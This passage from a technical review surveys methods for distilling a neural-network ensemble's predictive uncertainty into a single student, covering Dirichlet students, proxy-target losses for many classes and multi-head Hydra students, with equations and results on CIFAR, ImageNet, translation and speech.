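A high AUROC means that the student ranks images well, but Malinin and colleagues also wanted its uncertainties to equal the teacher's. They nearly matched on familiar CIFAR-10 images, but on unfamiliar images the student's total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were all consistently higher than the teacher's. Adding auxiliary data raised the total and aleatoric uncertainty further. The mean-distilled students, by contrast, usually had too little total uncertainty on unfamiliar images.

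Malinin and colleagues attribute the excess to the shape of the Dirichlet combined with the loss. Maximising the likelihood is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the distribution of the members' outputs to the student's distribution. This divergence is "zero-avoiding", meaning that the penalty grows without limit as the student's density at a member's output approaches zero. Putting density where no member's output lies is penalised much less. A student that can't match the members' outputs exactly therefore spreads its distribution widely enough to cover them all.

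This can inflate all three measures. For example, suppose an ensemble has two members that choose among ten classes and disagree about cat and dog. One gives cat a probability of 0.89 and dog 0.10, the other gives the reverse, and both give each of the other eight classes 0.00125. The best-fitting Dirichlet has parameters of about 2.06 each for cat and dog, and about 0.21 for each remaining class.

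| | Two members | Best-fitting Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the other eight classes together | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Total entropy | 0.76 | 1.70 |
| Expected aleatoric part | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| Mutual information | 0.36 | 0.45 |

The members disagree about cat and dog, but they all give each of the other eight classes a probability of 0.00125. A Dirichlet can't represent both facts, because it has only one total concentration. Spreading the draws between cat and dog requires a low total, but under a low total, a class with a very small parameter usually gets probabilities far below 0.00125, which would make the members' outputs unlikely. The fit therefore raises the eight small parameters, and together they account for 29% of the average prediction.

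The fitted Dirichlet can also understate the ensemble's mutual information. For two classes and members that output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the best-fitting Dirichlet has a mutual information of 0.26 nats, while the members' is 0.37. A Dirichlet can't concentrate its density at two separate interior points, so some of the density falls between them.

For an alarm, overestimating uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs is the safer error, and in these experiments it didn't harm the ranking. But it means an alarm threshold tuned on the teacher won't suit the student. The student also doesn't always overestimate. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the same method gave low epistemic uncertainty in some regions far from the data. Malinin and colleagues suggest more flexible outputs, such as a mixture of several Dirichlets.

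### Training the teacher and student together

The 2019 method requires a full ensemble whose members disagree on the transfer set. In *Self-Distribution Distillation*, Fathullah and Gales (2022) could not apply it to DenseNets on CIFAR-100 because the members were so confident on the training images that distillation became unstable. Their method instead trains a teacher and a student simultaneously inside one network.

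The body of the network turns an image into a list of features. Fathullah and Gales make several copies of the features, multiply each by random noise with an average of 1, and pass every copy through the final layer. Each copy yields a slightly different probability vector, and these vectors serve as the ensemble members' outputs. Fathullah and Gales train these outputs on the true labels in the usual way. The student passes the features through the same final layer without noise and turns the outputs into Dirichlet parameters.

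Maximising the likelihood directly had proved unstable in earlier work, so the method first fits a separate Dirichlet to the noisy predictions, then trains the student to match it by minimising the KL divergence. The noisy path is discarded after training. The remaining network has the same 0.8 million parameters as an ordinary network and takes the same 2.3 milliseconds per image.

The method greatly improved calibration. On CIFAR-100 without data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), ECE fell from 12.0% for an ordinary network to 2.5%, and accuracy rose from 74.6% to 75.7%. An ensemble of five reached 79.3% accuracy with an ECE of 1.4%, so the distilled network achieved only a small part of the ensemble's accuracy gain.

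It is less clear that the student's epistemic uncertainty is useful. In detecting SVHN digits, the student's mutual information had an AUROC of 81.2%, about the same as the 81.8% for an ordinary network's total entropy. The student's aleatoric uncertainty did best, at 87.7%. The teacher's design may explain the weak epistemic result. Adding noise before the last layer shows how sensitive one solution is to small changes, whereas separately trained networks can reach quite different solutions.

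Fathullah and Gales got better epistemic scores by training an ensemble of five of these networks and distilling their Dirichlets into a student that predicts a single one. The student's mutual information scored 87.6% on SVHN and 86.4% on LSUN, compared with 85.0% and 79.2% for an ordinary ensemble of five. But training the student this way takes about as much compute as the 2019 method, and self-distribution distillation was meant to avoid using that much.

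### The criticism of Dirichlet outputs learned from labels

Evidential deep learning trains a network to output Dirichlet parameters from labelled examples alone, without imitating an ensemble. Since 2022, several papers have argued that the epistemic uncertainty of these networks doesn't measure lack of knowledge. The argument may also apply to a distilled student, since it has the same kind of output.

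*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) uses a coin of unknown bias to explain the problem. A learner takes some tosses as data and outputs a distribution over the possible biases. A common loss draws biases from this distribution and averages their log losses on the observed tosses. Log loss is convex, so this average is never lower than the loss of the average bias. The loss is therefore lowest when the learner puts all its probability on a single value. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, it puts all its probability on a bias of 0.7, just as it would after 7,000 heads in 10,000.

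To prevent this collapse, developers add a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for departing from a flat distribution. The choice of $\lambda$ then largely determines the reported uncertainty. Bengs and colleagues simulated 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and measured the entropy of the learner's output on a scale from 0 for a single value to about 10 for a flat distribution. The entropy was 0 with $\lambda=0.00001$, 4.9 with $\lambda=0.1$ and 8.2 with $\lambda=10$.

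Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found errors in two of the proofs about penalised losses, and one of those theorems does not survive correction. But they derived a sharper result that supports the same conclusion. For several widely used losses, the ideal output at an input $x$ is a Dirichlet with parameters

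$$\alpha_c = 1+\frac{p_c(x)}{\lambda},$$

where $p_c(x)$ is the true probability of class $c$. For a fair coin and $\lambda=0.02$ this gives (26, 26), with a mutual information of 0.0095 nats. The number of training examples doesn't appear in the formula, so more data does not make the epistemic uncertainty vanish. Shen and colleagues confirmed this on real images. As they enlarged the training set, accuracy rose but mutual information hardly changed.

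Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose judging epistemic uncertainty against a reference distribution, which consists of the predictions at $x$ from many ordinary networks, each trained on a fresh training set of the same size. They compared this reference with the distributions from label-trained networks on a simulated problem whose training inputs covered only half of the input range. The label-trained distributions differed substantially from the reference, especially in the half without data, and changing $\lambda$ didn't remove the mismatch.

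Label-trained networks may still be useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Jürgens and colleagues point out that detection needs only relative scores, and Shen and colleagues recommend treating these networks as detectors whose scores have no statistical meaning as epistemic uncertainty.

### How far the criticism reaches a distilled student

The collapse depends on learning from labels. Bengs and colleagues note that one could fit a Dirichlet by maximum likelihood given a sample of probability vectors drawn from it. Labels can't provide such a sample, since each input has only one true probability vector. An ensemble's predictions do form a sample, but of what the training procedure produces rather than of the true probabilities.

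With real members, collapsing makes the loss much worse. Suppose the members output probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and the student outputs Dirichlet parameters (50, 50), which concentrate the density near an even split. The log density at each member's output is about −48, compared with about 0.1 under the best-fitting Dirichlet. The student has a definite target, and its uncertainty doesn't depend on an arbitrary $\lambda$.

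Shen and colleagues agree and recommend distillation. They also answer another objection, a 2023 proof by Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman that virtually no loss can reward a learner for reporting its epistemic uncertainty correctly. The proof covers losses that score the student on labels drawn from the target distribution. It doesn't apply to the distillation loss, which compares the student with that distribution directly.

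The experiments support distillation less consistently than the theory does. Shen and colleagues trained several kinds of Dirichlet network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on four sets of unfamiliar or corrupted images, using mutual information as the score. The 2019 method with 100 members had an average AUROC of 93.3%. Their own variant, which trains each of the 100 members on a random 80% of the data, reached 94.9%. Belief Matching, which learns from labels alone, reached 94.3%. A version of self-distribution distillation that trained the noisy network before distilling it reached 87.8%. On CIFAR-100, which is harder, they report that distilling an ensemble has a clear advantage.

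Malinin and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2019, using a label-trained Dirichlet network that learned to give flat outputs on auxiliary images. On CIFAR-10, this network detected LSUN images better than a Dirichlet student given the same auxiliary images (95.8% against 93.8%), but it was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 12.0% against the student's 2.2%. On CIFAR-100, its ECE was 37.9% against the student's 5.6%, though they caution that the auxiliary images were a poor choice for the label-trained network on that dataset.

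The epistemic uncertainty of the student with resampled members also fell steadily as Shen and colleagues added training data, as it should but doesn't in label-trained networks. They leave a full theoretical analysis of this result to future work. The result also depends on the teacher, since if the teacher doesn't become more certain with more data, nothing in its training would make the student do so.

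*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) discusses an argument that epistemic error has two parts, a bias that the ensemble members share and a variance between them. Disagreement measures only the variance, so even a perfect student inherits its teacher's inability to detect shared mistakes.

Hoarau proposes a test that can reveal some of these failures. It groups inputs on which a model outputs the same distribution over probabilities, and compares the variance of that distribution with the average squared gap between its draws and the actual frequency of the label. For example, if half the members of an ensemble output 0.9 for a class and half output 0.1 on every input in a group, the variance is 0.16. If the class is correct for half of those inputs, the average squared gap is also 0.16, and the model passes. If the class is correct for 90% of them, the gap is 0.32, twice the variance,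 so the model understates its error. The same test could be applied to a Dirichlet student, but only on inputs with labels.

The part of the criticism that matters most for unfamiliar inputs also applies to distilled students. The label-trained networks of Jürgens and colleagues did especially badly where they had no training data. A student distilled only on the teacher's training images has no targets in such regions either, so its output there depends on how it extrapolates. The members' outputs provide meaningful targets only for inputs on which someone has queried the teacher.

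## Dirichlet distillation with many classes

The 2019 experiments used datasets with 10, 100 and 200 classes. ImageNet has 1,000, and a translation system picks each token (a word or piece of a word) from a list of about 40,000. In *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021) found that training with the likelihood loss did not even begin to converge on tasks of this size. They traced the problem to the loss's gradient and replaced the loss with one that gives the student a single target Dirichlet for each input.

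### Why the likelihood loss stalls

Training computes the gradient of the loss for each of the student's logits and passes these gradients back to the weights, so a class with a large gradient has a large influence on what the student learns. With parameters $\alpha_k=e^{z_k}$, the gradient of the likelihood loss for one logit is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k}=\alpha_k\Big[\psi(\alpha_k)-\psi(\alpha_0)-\frac1M\sum_{m}\ln\pi_{m,k}\Big].$$

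For mean distillation, the gradient is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0-\bar\pi_k$, where $\bar\pi_k$ is the members' average probability for class $k$. This is the difference between two probabilities, so it is almost zero for a class to which both student and teacher assign very low probability.

The bracket in the likelihood gradient is a difference between log-probabilities, because $\psi(\alpha_k)-\psi(\alpha_0)$ is the average log-probability of class $k$ under the student's Dirichlet. Logarithms magnify errors in tiny probabilities. If the student gives a class 0.001 and the teacher gives it 0.0000001, the probabilities differ by about 0.001, but their logarithms differ by 9.2.

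Ryabinin and colleagues analyse an untrained student whose parameters all equal 1. The teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.9999 and divides the remaining 0.0001 equally among the other classes. Putting these values into the formula gives the following gradient sizes.

| Number of classes | Gradient for the correct class | Gradient for each other class | Correct class's share of the total |
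|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 8.6 | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 0.09% |
| 40,000 | 11.2 | 8.6 | 0.003% |

Under mean distillation, the correct class's share in this example is 50% for any number of classes. Under the likelihood loss, the student has to fit the unlikely classes almost perfectly before the correct class has much influence. For a photograph of a dog, most of the training would go into learning whether the ensemble members give an unlikely class such as "teapot" a probability of one in ten million or one in a hundred million.

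The imbalance shrinks later in training but doesn't disappear. Suppose a student with 1,000 classes and a total concentration of 90,000 gives the correct class a probability of 0.9995 instead of 0.9999. The correct class's share of the gradient is then about 4%. If the student is equally confident in a wrong class, the gradient is about 1.45 million for that class and 1.5 for the correct one, whereas under mean distillation both would be about 1. One such mistake can outweigh the gradients from the rest of the batch.

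On a toy problem with points along spiral arms, the likelihood-trained student without temperature annealing had an error rate of 2.0% with three classes and 4.9% with ten, and its training failed with twenty. The teacher's error rate fell from 1.1% to 0.5% over the same range. Annealing probably helped the 2019 method work with up to 200 classes, because a high temperature raises the probabilities of unlikely classes.

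### One target Dirichlet in place of the members

The remedy is to summarise the members' outputs as a Dirichlet and train the student to match it. The Dirichlet's mean is the members' average prediction, and its total concentration comes from reverse mutual information, a measure of the members' disagreement.

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, introduced this measure. Ordinary mutual information averages the KL divergence from each member's prediction to the ensemble's average, and reverse mutual information swaps the two distributions:

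$$\mathrm{RMI}=\frac1M\sum_{m}\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar\pi\,\big\|\,\pi_m\big)=\sum_k\bar\pi_k\Big(\ln\bar\pi_k-\frac1M\sum_m\ln\pi_{m,k}\Big).$$

Like mutual information, RMI is zero only when all members agree, and the two measures are nearly equal when disagreement is small. Mutual information can't exceed the logarithm of the number of members, but RMI has no upper limit, because a member that gives almost no probability to a class the others favour contributes a very large term. Mutual information equals total entropy minus its expected aleatoric part, but RMI does not.

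The target's total concentration is

$$\beta_0=\frac{K-1}{2\,\mathrm{RMI}},\qquad \beta_k=\bar\pi_k\,\beta_0 .$$

This formula comes from *Estimating a Dirichlet distribution* (Minka, 2000). Minka fixes the Dirichlet's mean and replaces the gamma functions in its likelihood with Stirling's approximation, a simpler formula that is accurate for large values. As a function of the total concentration $s$, the log-likelihood per member is then $\tfrac{K-1}{2}\ln s - s\,\mathrm{RMI}$ plus a constant, which is largest at $s=(K-1)/(2\,\mathrm{RMI})$. Minka offers this only as a starting value for a more exact iterative calculation.

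In a two-class example where the members output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each class has an average probability of 0.5, whose logarithm is −0.693, and an average log-probability of −1.204. RMI is the difference, 0.511, so the concentration is $1/(2\times0.511)=0.98$.

| Members' outputs | Mutual information | RMI | Estimated concentration | Exact maximum-likelihood value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.368 | 0.511 | 0.98 | 1.29 |
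| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.0201 | 0.0204 | 24.5 | 25.0 |

The target is much more concentrated when the members nearly agree, as it should be. The estimate is within about 2% of the exact value in the second row but about 24% too low in the first, where the parameters are below 1 and Stirling's approximation is poor. The student therefore learns from an approximate target, although the two cases are still in the right order.

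Ryabinin and colleagues then add 1 to every parameter of both the target and the student, because the functions in the loss change steeply near zero. Most parameters are in that range when there are 1,000 classes and one has nearly all the probability. For example, $\psi(0.01)$ is about −100.6, while $\psi(1.01)$ is about −0.56.

The added ones have to be removed when the student makes predictions. Suppose the total concentration is 50 and one of 1,000 classes has an average probability of 0.9, so its parameter is 45. With the ones included, its average probability would be $46/1050$, or about 4%. A student that matches the target exactly has $e^{z_k}=\beta_k$, so normalizing $e^{z_k}$ alone gives the ordinary class probabilities.

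The last change is to reverse the KL divergence. Maximising likelihood corresponds to the forward direction, from the teacher's distribution to the student's, but using the target Dirichlet in that direction makes the gradient problem worse. With 1,000 classes, an untrained student and a target concentration of 100,000, the correct class's share of the gradient is 0.007% before the ones are added. With the reverse divergence, from the student's distribution to the target, it is 62%.

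Written out, the reverse divergence shows why. Let $q$ be the student's Dirichlet, with the ones included. Dividing the divergence by $\beta_0$ and dropping a constant gives the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim q}\Big[-\sum_k\bar\pi_k\ln\pi_k\Big]+\frac{1}{\beta_0}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy between the teacher's average prediction and draws from the student's Dirichlet. It weights each log-probability by $\bar\pi_k$, so a class with a probability of one in ten million has very little weight. The second term pulls the student towards a flat Dirichlet, most strongly where the members disagree and $\beta_0$ is small.

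Dirichlet networks trained on labels use a loss of the same form, but with an arbitrary constant $\lambda$ in place of $1/\beta_0$. In distillation, $1/\beta_0$ comes from the ensemble members' disagreement on each input.

### Results on ImageNet

The ImageNet teacher was an ensemble of ten ResNet-50 image classifiers. In the final NeurIPS version of their paper, Ryabinin and colleagues report an accuracy of 79.0% for the teacher, 77.1% for the Dirichlet student, 77.0% for a mean-distilled student and 75.9% for a single network. The new loss therefore converges with 1,000 classes, and the resulting student is no less accurate than the mean-distilled one.

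They measured calibration on the ordinary validation images and on three altered test sets with the same classes. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, ImageNet-C contains corrupted images, and ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions such as paintings. The table gives ECE in percent.

| Model | Validation | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
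| Single network | 4.8 | 51.1 | 11.3 | 21.3 |
| Mean-distilled student | 1.6 | 46.8 | 5.8 | 15.8 |
| Dirichlet student | 1.6 | 42.9 | 4.7 | 12.1 |
| Teacher | 2.3 | 42.0 | 4.5 | 9.8 |

On validation images, both students were better calibrated than the teacher. On the altered images, the Dirichlet student came closer to the teacher than the mean-distilled student did, so training on the members' spread helped even its average predictions.

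Detection of new classes was much worse. The next table gives the AUROC for distinguishing validation images from images in ImageNet-O, whose classes are absent from ImageNet. The mutual information column comes from the final version and the RMI column from the first preprint. The "target Dirichlet" row uses no student. It summarises the teacher's outputs on the test images with the concentration formula.

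| Source of the score | Total entropy | Mutual information | RMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 50.7 | – | – |
| Mean-distilled student | 48.8 | – | – |
| Dirichlet student | 52.1 | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| Target Dirichlet | 54.6 | 56.2 | 62.9 |
| Teacher | 54.6 | 61.2 | 62.7 |

The teacher was not a strong detector here, but the disagreement among its members carried information that total entropy did not capture. With RMI as the score, the target Dirichlet did as well as the teacher (62.9% against 62.7%), while the student scored 53.2%, close to chance. A Dirichlet can therefore represent this information. It was lost because the student, which had learned to match the targets on ImageNet's training images, did not generalise to images of new classes.

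When uncertainty is measured by mutual information, however, the target Dirichlet scored five points below the teacher, so some of the loss does come from the summary. This is probably because the formula sets the concentration from RMI, so the target almost automatically preserves the teacher's ranking by RMI, but not necessarily its ranking by mutual information. The student scored 53.2% by either measure, so changing the measure doesn't recover the signal.

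Good calibration was thus no sign that the student could recognise new classes, even though the calibration tests included heavily altered images.

The Dirichlet student did follow the teacher closely in separating the three altered test sets from validation images. With mutual information, its AUROC was 84.7% on ImageNet-A (87.2% for the teacher), 77.4% on ImageNet-C (78.1%) and 81.9% on ImageNet-R (84.4%). However, the mean-distilled student, using plain entropy, did better than the Dirichlet student on all three, at 87.2%, 80.8% and 83.9%. Disagreement had an advantage over entropy only on ImageNet-O, and the Dirichlet student lost most of that advantage.

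Later tests by other researchers have been less favourable. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used the same loss as a baseline for its own method. On CIFAR-100 the student's accuracy was 67.6%, against 81.4% for the teacher and 77% to 80% for four of the five other kinds of student. Its ECE of 7.4% was the lowest of any student's, but about five times the teacher's. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many classes as ImageNet, so the number of classes can't explain the poor accuracy. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (Abbasi, 2026) found that with 102 classes of network traffic, the likelihood loss was unstable and the replacement did badly at detecting unknown traffic.

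### Results on translation and speech

A translation model predicts each token from the source sentence and the tokens before it. The student therefore outputs a separate Dirichlet at every position, and the training loss is the average over positions.

RMI is more practical than mutual information for such models because it averages over translations from the combined ensemble, which the system produces anyway. Estimating the mutual information of whole translations properly requires sampling translations from each member separately. In these experiments, the system kept the five most promising candidates as it generated each translation.

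Ryabinin and colleagues distilled an ensemble of ten large Transformer networks trained on WMT17, a standard English–German dataset. All ten members had to be in GPU memory during training, so they had to use small batches and add up gradients over 32 steps. The Dirichlet student scored 29.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, compared with 29.4 for the mean-distilled student, 28.8 for a single network and 30.1 for the teacher ensemble.

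The detection tests used English news sentences as familiar inputs. The unfamiliar inputs were sentences with shuffled tokens, transcripts of English speech, and news sentences in German or French, languages the model was not meant to take as input. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Unfamiliar input | Mean-distilled student, entropy | Teacher, entropy | Dirichlet student, RMI | Teacher, RMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
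| Shuffled tokens | 79.5 | 83.7 | 97.1 | 97.4 |
| Speech transcripts | 75.9 | 67.8 | 78.5 | 73.7 |
| German | 35.4 | 39.5 | 70.9 | 82.4 |
| French | 15.6 | 25.0 | 60.1 | 73.6 |

This is stronger evidence for distribution distillation than the ImageNet results. Entropy did worse than chance on German and French, where an AUROC below 50% means that the models were usually more certain about the foreign sentences than about the English ones. Entropy is the only score available from a mean-distilled student. The Dirichlet student's RMI detected the foreign sentences better than chance and nearly matched the teacher on shuffled tokens. But it kept only about two thirds of the teacher's margin over chance on German, and less than half on French.

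On speech transcripts the student scored higher than its teacher, 78.5% to 73.7%. This makes it a better detector, but it also means the student did not reproduce the teacher's uncertainty. Copying the members' disagreement probably explains little of the gain, because the mean-distilled student also beat the teacher when both used entropy, 75.9% to 67.8%.

Speech recognition was harder. With a six-member ensemble and 5,000 possible tokens, the Dirichlet student got 7.1% of words wrong, compared with 6.1% for a single network and 4.2% for the teacher. Ryabinin and colleagues think the student was undertrained. On recordings of meetings, the student's RMI had an AUROC of 75.2%, compared with 94.8% for the teacher and 94.4% for a single network's entropy.

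The student's mutual information scored exactly 50.0% on all three unfamiliar speech datasets, although its RMI, computed from the same Dirichlets, reached 98.8% on French speech. Rounding error is a plausible cause, since it can erase the small difference between total entropy and its aleatoric part when the concentration is very large.

Later work on text has tried other methods. *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (2023) models the members' logits instead of their probabilities, and *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) applies the likelihood loss to classification with large language models.

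## Distilling into one body with many heads

A Dirichlet distribution often can't match the pattern of the members' outputs, but a student that imitates each member separately avoids this problem. *Hydra* (Tran, Veeling and colleagues, 2020) does this with one network that splits near its end. The early layers, called the body, turn an input into a list of features. Several small networks, called heads, each turn those features into class probabilities. Each head imitates one ensemble member, so the disagreement among the heads approximates the disagreement among the members.

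### A separate target for each head

If $p_m$ is the prediction of member $m$ and $q_m$ is the prediction of its head, the Hydra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Hydra}}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_m(x)\,\big\|\,q_m(x)\big)\Big].$$

Multi-head distillation computes a divergence for each ensemble member and then averages the divergences, so each member's prediction remains a separate target. Mean distillation averages the predictions first, which leaves the student only their average to match.

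Suppose two members output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). A mean-distilled student minimizes its loss by outputting (0.5, 0.5). A Hydra student whose two heads both output (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0.368 nats. Its loss falls to zero only when each head matches its own member.

The members' mutual information in this example is also 0.368 nats, which follows from a general rule. If all heads give the same output $q$, then

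$$\frac1M\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,q)=I+\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q),$$

where $I$ is the members' mutual information and $\bar p$ is their average prediction. A student with identical heads can therefore reduce its loss to $I$ but no further. Making the heads differ can lower the loss by at most $I$, which is often tiny on the teacher's training images. Training then puts little pressure on the heads to differ.

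Each head also has to stay paired with one ensemble member throughout training. If a head were trained on every member's predictions, it would learn their average, because cross-entropy is linear in the target. When Ferianc and Rodrigues (2022) shuffled the members among the heads in *Simple Regularisation for Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation*, the student captured none of the teacher's uncertainty.

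### Two training phases

Tran and colleagues first train the body with a single head on the members' average prediction, which is ordinary mean distillation. Once this converges, they make one copy of the head for each member and train each copy on that member's predictions. Both phases can use a temperature to soften the predictions. Some students failed to converge without the first phase, and where other starting points worked, the two-phase method was usually faster.

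The drawback is that the copied heads start the second phase identical, so all their disagreement has to develop during that phase, and the loss may do little to create it. The body also starts that phase with features learned for predicting the average.

### Where the body ends, and what the heads cost

The design lies between a full ensemble, where the body has no layers and each head is a complete network, and a mean-distilled student, where the body includes every layer and only one output is left. Ending the body earlier gives the heads more freedom to differ but saves less computation.

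For CIFAR-10, the members were ResNet-20 networks, which consist mostly of residual blocks (short stacks of layers with a connection that skips over them). The body was everything before the last block, and each head had its own last block and output layer. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the body was the members' hidden layers, and each head added two more hidden layers of 100 units.

The table gives the cost on CIFAR-10 with 50 members, with percentages relative to the ensemble.

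| Model | Parameters | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 50 members | 13.7 million | 40.9 billion |
| Hydra | 3.95 million (28.7%) | 5.45 billion (13.3%) |
| Mean-distilled or Dirichlet student | 0.27 million (2%) | 0.82 billion (2%) |

Hydra is much smaller than the ensemble, but it has 14 times as many parameters as a Dirichlet student and needs almost seven times as many operations. Each extra head therefore adds about 27% of a full network's parameters and 12% of its operations. For a five-member ensemble, the same design would need about 42% of the ensemble's parameters and 29% of its operations.

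### Results from 2020

The table shows the results of Tran and colleagues on CIFAR-10 test images.

| Model | Accuracy | NLL | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 92.3% | 0.239 | 0.1055 |
| Mean-distilled student | 89.3% | 0.360 | – |
| Dirichlet student | 87.3% | 0.439 | 0.0280 |
| Hydra | 89.9% | 0.318 | 0.0074 |

Hydra had the best likelihood of the three students and closed about a third of the gap between the mean-distilled student and the teacher. Some of this gain may come from its size, since the other students were much smaller.

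However, Hydra's disagreement was about a fourteenth of the teacher's, even on familiar images, while the Dirichlet student's was about a quarter. If Hydra's disagreement had shrunk by the same factor on every input, its AUROC would be the same as the teacher's. But Tran and colleagues do not report AUROC, so their results do not show how well Hydra detects unfamiliar inputs.

They instead report the average absolute difference between the student's mutual information and the teacher's, shown in the next table (lower is better).

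| Test images | Dirichlet student | Hydra |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unaltered | 0.000026 | 0.000031 |
| MNIST, shifted sideways | 0.194 | 0.155 |
| MNIST, rotated | 0.294 | 0.053 |
| Fashion-MNIST, for students trained on MNIST | 0.164 | 0.272 |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 0.088 | 0.098 |
| CIFAR-10, shifted with wrap-around | 0.133 | 0.165 |
| CIFAR-10, skewed | 0.088 | 0.094 |
| SVHN, for students trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.392 | 0.361 |

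Hydra was closer to the teacher on the altered digits and on SVHN, while the Dirichlet student was closer on images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and on all three CIFAR-10 sets. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the gap between the students is larger than the variation between runs only on the altered digits.

The Dirichlet student's reported average difference of 0.000026 from the teacher on unaltered MNIST is doubtful. Elsewhere, the paper gives average mutual information on these images as 0.116 for the student and 0.00001 for the teacher, which are too far apart for so small a difference. If 0.116 is correct, Hydra was much closer to the teacher.

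A small average difference between the student's and teacher's disagreement can also make the student look better than it is. The teacher's disagreement averages 0.1055 on the CIFAR-10 test images, so a student with zero disagreement on every image would differ from it by 0.1055 on average. Hydra's average difference is 0.098, only 7% lower.

Tran and colleagues looked more closely at the wrap-around images, on which Hydra did worse. Hydra came closest to the teacher in accuracy and likelihood, but the Dirichlet student came closer in mutual information because its uncertainties were larger overall. Giving each head three residual blocks instead of one seemed to improve Hydra's uncertainty, as one would expect if the single-block heads had too little freedom.

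More recent results from Park and colleagues are also mixed. On CIFAR-100, Hydra was far more accurate than the Dirichlet student, but its ECE was higher, at 12.7%, and its NLL was slightly worse, at 1.29 against 1.24. They argue that small networks vary less than large ones and that sharing weights reduces the variation further. They also object that Hydra treats the members as fixed rather than as random draws. Sharing weights can't be the only cause of the poor calibration, because a set of separate small students had an ECE of 12.9%.

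### Why a shared body limits disagreement

All the heads receive the same features, so if the body gives two inputs identical features, each head gives them identical probabilities, and the heads disagree equally about both. Suppose the body of a digit classifier turns the letter B into the same features as an 8. If the heads are all confident about the 8, they will be just as confident about the B, however much their weights differ. Separately trained networks each learn their own features, and some might detect the straight left edge of the B.

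Şuteu and Şerban (2026), in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, express this limit as an exact split of mutual information. Let $Y$ be the predicted label, $\theta$ the weights of the body, and $\phi$ the weights specific to each member. In an ensemble where both vary,

$$I[Y;(\theta,\phi)\mid x]=\underbrace{I[Y;\theta\mid x]}_{\text{differences between bodies}}+\underbrace{I[Y;\phi\mid x,\theta]}_{\text{differences on one body}}.$$

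Suppose an ensemble has two bodies, A and B, with two heads on each. The heads on A assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 to a class, and the heads on B assign it 0.3 and 0.1. The mutual information across all four networks is 0.225 nats, of which 0.193 comes from differences between the bodies. With only body A, the mutual information would be 0.032 nats.

Şuteu and Şerban expect the missing part to be small on corrupted versions of familiar images, which the body can still represent, and large on unfamiliar images. They tested this with ensembles whose members share nearly all their weights but scale the features differently and have their own output layers. An ensemble they built for ImageNet from a pretrained image model had the lowest ECE of the four methods compared, at 1.1%. But its AUROC on unfamiliar images that resemble the training data was 78.0%, slightly below the 79.0% of a single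 network.

Results were less consistent for networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, the shared design had an AUROC of 92.9% with a large network, compared with 96.0% for a deep ensemble. On CIFAR-100, it scored 82.6% and the ensemble 67.9%, although the ensemble was unusually weak there and a single network scored 64.2%. Şuteu and Şerban suggest that training from scratch lets the members shape the shared features, whereas most of these features are already fixed in a pretrained body.

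These ensembles learned from labels, so the limit may be less strict for a distilled student. With enough capacity, its shared body could learn all the features needed to reproduce every member's output. But the student learns to match the members only on the transfer set. If the members almost agree there, the student can reach a low loss without learning the features needed to reproduce their disagreement elsewhere.

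*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) gives some evidence of how much sharing a body reduces the spread among heads. It studied a model that predicts a four-legged robot's movements using five heads on one body. Each member shares 89% of its parameters with the others, and their spread is much smaller than their errors. Five separately trained models reduced the ratio of error to spread by a factor of 2.0 for forecasts of 100 steps, but they had 3.5 times as many parameters, and in a comparison at equal capacity the improvement was too small to confirm. Even the separate models were far too confident, according to a companion study, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026). Sharing a body is therefore at most one cause of the small spread.

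Adding more heads does not reliably improve the epistemic signal. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that five varied heads on a shared language model gave a better signal than fifteen heads with identical settings, whose predictions converged.

### Pushing the heads apart

Ferianc and Rodrigues tried to restore the lost disagreement with a method they call Hydra+. It trains all the heads from the start in a single session, using a loss with four parts:

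$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)L_1+\alpha\big[(1-\beta)L_2+\beta L_3\big]+\lambda L_4 .$$

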